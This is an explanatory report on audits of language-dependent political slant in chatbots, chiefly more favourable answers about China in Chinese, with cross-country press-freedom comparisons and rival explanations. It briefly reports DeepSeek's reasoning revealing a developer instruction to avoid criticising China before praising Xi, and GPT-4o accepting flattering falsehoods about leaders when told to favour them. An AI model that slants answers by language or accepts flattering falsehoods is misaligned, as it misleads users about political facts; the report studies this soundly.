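Their own figures give slight evidence of such a leaning, since all seven base models were more favorable to China when tested in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 on the same scale. Most of the differences are small, and the Chinese version of the test may have contributed to them, because the researchers had the scenarios translated in the style of Xinhua.

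## Whether commercial chatbots show the effect, and what else could explain it

If state-media text makes a model more favorable to China mainly in Chinese, the model should answer the same question more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this prediction on commercial models with a blind comparison of translated answers.

### The researchers' own questions

The nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China, such as whether the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, is a "rubber stamp". On average, 75.3% of the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language prompt as more positive. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%. The team had registered the design in advance, which limited how far it could adjust the analysis to fit the results.

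Language still made a difference on individual questions outside China. The raters leaned clearly toward the Chinese-prompted answer on some and toward the English-prompted one on others, and these roughly canceled out to give the 52.8%.

The larger test used LLM judges and 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese-prompted answer more favorable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The percentage was higher for the larger model from each company. That fits the finding that larger models memorize more of their training data, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

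Neither language produced clearly more favorable answers about the United States or Britain. For Russia and North Korea, though, the answer to the Chinese prompt was judged more favorable between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model. Chinese patriotism would not explain a more favorable view of North Korea, but Chinese state media might, because it also defends other authoritarian governments.

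### Questions from real users

Few people may ask chatbots such questions, so the team estimated how common they are using WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations from people who shared their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of its 122,958 Chinese-language conversations, 21,557 contained a keyword linked to Chinese politics. The researchers read a random sample of 1,003 of these and found that 98 opened with a request about Chinese politics. Applying that share to all 21,557 gives an estimate of about 2,106 such conversations, or 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations.

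Only 29 of the 98 asked for information or an opinion, about 0.5% of Chinese conversations. Another 46 asked the model to write something, often a school essay or a text for work.

The team audited the models with 822 WildChat requests that mention Xi or the Communist Party, plus 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao. All the models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese.

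An independent test used writing requests closer to those people often make. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked four models for letters, reports, novel plots and other texts about 60 political issues from American and Chinese news. Each model received 36,000 requests, half in each language. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con". The table gives the share of texts rated "only pro".

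| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

These figures show the size of the shift, which a favorability rate can't. Wholly favorable texts about China became two to five times as common in Chinese, but 43% to 50% of the Chinese texts on these issues were still neutral.

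Some of the shift may have nothing to do with China. GPT-4o-mini's share of "only pro" texts rose by 16.1 percentage points on China issues and by 8.3 points on US issues, so models may write more positively in Chinese. But the US issues are an imperfect comparison because they came from Chinese news and include China's panda diplomacy and its cooperation with Russia against the United States, where a favorable text may well favor China.

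### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. Waight and colleagues tested this only in countries that are home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, because no single government could shape most of the text in a language such as Spanish. They compared answers in the national language with answers in English and related the results to the World Press Freedom Index, which the group Reporters Without Borders compiles from questionnaires and counts of abuses against journalists.

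Of the 6,051 questions, 4,941 were about the 37 countries themselves. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favorably in its national language. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models were somewhat less favorable in the national language. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

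The remaining 1,110 questions were a placebo test about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The answers generally showed no such link with press freedom, so the pattern isn't just due to some languages producing warmer answers about everything. However, answers about China were somewhat more favorable in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

The team also repeated the test on 30% of the questions, using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. The pattern held for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Chinese was the harder test because Chinese state media supports other authoritarian governments, which could narrow the gap.

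The 37 countries provide fewer than 37 independent pieces of evidence, because neighbors share more than press laws, such as history, wealth and political habits. The six countries with the freest press are all Nordic or Baltic, and four of the ten with the least free press are in Central Asia. Waight and colleagues also measured press freedom, not how much state text was in the models' training data in each language.

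### The 2026 rerun

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so the team tested nine newer ones: GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. According to *Model Audit*, a page of the companion website, all nine answered more favorably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favorable one in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favorable to China.

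The cross-country pattern also held in the newer models, which Good Authority illustrates with GPT-5.5. For these models as a group, the team reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries, the original 37 plus China. Differences in press freedom therefore statistically account for about 79% of the variation among countries, but the correlation does not establish the cause.

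A panel of six language models judged most of the answers. Four were also among the models being tested, but averaging the panel's ratings limits the influence of any one judge. However, *Cross-National Audit* reports that a single judge rated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 in the cross-country test.

The team also changed how it treated refusals. In the original procedure, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so a model that refused only in English would have looked favorable to China in Chinese. The rerun drops any question that a model refused in either language. This removes 22.5% of the main test's questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the cross-country test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. The models often said they shouldn't comment on foreign leaders, so dropping the refused questions probably affects the results for other countries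 more than those for China.

The new rates aren't directly comparable with the old ones because the judges and the treatment of refusals changed. The rerun also doesn't include the models the leading companies have released since.

### Separating the developer from the data

Chinese law binds DeepSeek's developer but not OpenAI, so comparing their models can help separate a developer's choices from the effect of web data. Waight and colleagues put their questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o and compared the answers within each language. DeepSeek's answer was more favorable to China on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. GPT-4o was more favorable to the United States, Germany and Britain.

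For the newer models, *Cross-Model Audit* ranks all 18 combinations of model and language on one scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Each combination i gets a strength s, and the chance that its answer is judged more favorable than that of combination j is

P(i beats j) = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favorable to China in both languages. Its odds were about 40 times those of an average model, so it should rank as more favorable than an average model in about 98% of comparisons. This suggests that a developer's choices can raise favorability in every language, whereas web data mainly creates a difference between languages. The American models show that difference even though their developers have no legal duty to Beijing.

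An earlier comparison found the language difference in both a Chinese and an American model. For *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names or places, then put them to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. In simplified Chinese, GPT-4o flagged Chinese state propaganda in 82 of DeepSeek's answers and 58 of o3-mini-high's. The counts were 29 and 19 in traditional Chinese, and 1 and 2 in English. Propaganda was rare in both models, but how often it appeared depended far more on the language of the question than on who had built the model.

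This audit has a weakness that the *Nature* study avoids. GPT-4o rated the answers in their original languages, so it may have applied a different standard to Chinese text. One of its criteria was formulaic language and slogans, which are probably easier to recognize in the original Chinese.

GPT-4o flagged hostility to the United States in 60 of DeepSeek's simplified Chinese answers but in none of o3-mini-high's, in any language. OpenAI's model may have learned official praise of China without the official attacks on America, or post-training may have removed the attacks.

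In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the idea that post-training filters out attacks more than praise. They told GPT-4o how favorably to view a leader, then asked whether it agreed with false statements about that person. Instructions to view the leader more favorably made it much more likely to accept flattering falsehoods, but affected its response to hostile ones far less.

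The same study found that DeepSeek did not consistently favor China. In English, DeepSeek rated Xi higher than GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral did, but it rated French president Emmanuel Macron above Xi. It also scored Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek learned Western views from its English training data. Its ratings of Xi and China rose when they asked in Chinese. These results are compatible with the 99% figure, because a model can be more favorable to China than GPT-4o is without rating China above France.

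DeepSeek's written reasoning also suggested that its developer controlled its answers. When the researchers asked it to rate Xi, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to avoid commenting on China's domestic policies, then pledged support for Xi's leadership in its answer. Web text alone is unlikely to produce such a deliberate instruction.

### Rival explanations

People who write in Chinese may think better of China regardless of what the Publicity Department orders, but national pride alone would also produce the gap in free countries, where it doesn't appear. In the pretraining experiment, scripted news also made the model more favorable to China than ordinary Chinese web text did. Independent opinion could still contribute, since the ordinary text also made the model more favorable, but its effect is hard to measure separately because people form their views of the government partly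 from the news it controls.

Censorship could produce the gap by leaving less criticism in the training data, even if models never saw a scripted article. The cross-country study can't separate this effect from that of text the state adds. Its results held with other measures of media freedom, including measures of online censorship and of a state's ability to promote a single doctrine through the media. The distinction matters to developers because deleting state articles from a dataset wouldn't restore criticism that nobody was allowed to publish.

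Post-training is harder to rule out, since Bladon and Bent found that it created most of the favoritism between countries in the models they tested. A company might use different raters for Chinese, or far fewer examples. But the gap appears in models from five developers, each with its own post-training. To also explain the cross-country result, post-training would have to vary with press freedom across 37 languages. That could happen if companies put less work into the languages of poorer and less free countries, but Icelandic and Estonian are small languages too, and Iceland and Estonia don't show the gap expected of less free countries. Even if companies did put less work into those languages, weak post-training might only explain why a slant from pretraining survived.

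A model might also infer from a question in Chinese that the user lives in China, and answer more politely or cautiously. This would explain the difference between simplified and traditional Chinese in Huang and colleagues' results as well as state text does, because the two scripts have different readers. Simple flattery doesn't fit the cross-country results, since readers in the freest countries get no warmer answers about their own governments. But adapting to the reader could still explain those results if the model has learned that criticism is normal in Denmark and risky in Turkmenistan.

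A side study by Waight and colleagues suggests that older models adapted to readers less than one might expect. The team asked three models in 56 languages when children should receive particular vaccines. Where a country's official schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American timing between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time. A model that tailored its answers to the reader's country should have given the American timing less often, unless it didn't know the local schedule. None of these audits ran the more direct test, which would be to keep the language fixed and change the country where the user claims to live.

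Part of the gap for China may well also reflect a negative slant in English. Hostile English-language coverage of China would raise the favorability rate even if the Chinese answers were perfectly fair. In Lim and Röttger's test, 33.4% of GPT-4o-mini's English texts on China issues leaned against the subject and 11.2% leaned in favor. In Chinese, 17.9% leaned against and 31.3% in favor, so neither language is a neutral baseline. The Spanish comparison shows that English doesn't create the cross-country pattern, but it covered the 37 countries and not China, so it doesn't rule out a slant in English on China.

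Judge error is the least convincing alternative explanation. Human raters also found the gap. Three research assistants labeled a sample of the LLM judges' comparisons, and using their majority verdicts to correct the estimates changed little. In the cross-country study, the results were nearly the same when GPT-4o replaced Claude 3 Opus as the judge of Claude's answers. Translation may still have altered the tone of some answers. The Claude results in that study were somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the national language instead of English, but the differences between free and unfree countries remained.

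### What internal translation would change

A company could close the language gap without changing its training data by having its chatbot translate every Chinese question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Users asking in Chinese and in English would then get essentially the same answer, and the favorability rate would fall to about 50%. Waight and colleagues point out that this, like extensive further training, would remove only a visible symptom of the influence.

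The pretraining experiment showed that state text can affect English answers too, and internal translation would pass that influence on to everyone. Chinese-speaking users would probably get less of the Chinese state's slant than they do now, but they would also get any slant in the English data.

The company could just as easily translate every question into Chinese, which would again remove the gap but give English-speaking users the more favorable answers. A model can have a narrow gap and still strongly favor China in both languages, as DeepSeek V4 Pro already does. If companies adopted internal translation, the two-language test would no longer detect the influence, so auditors would have to compare different models in the same language or check answers against an outside standard.
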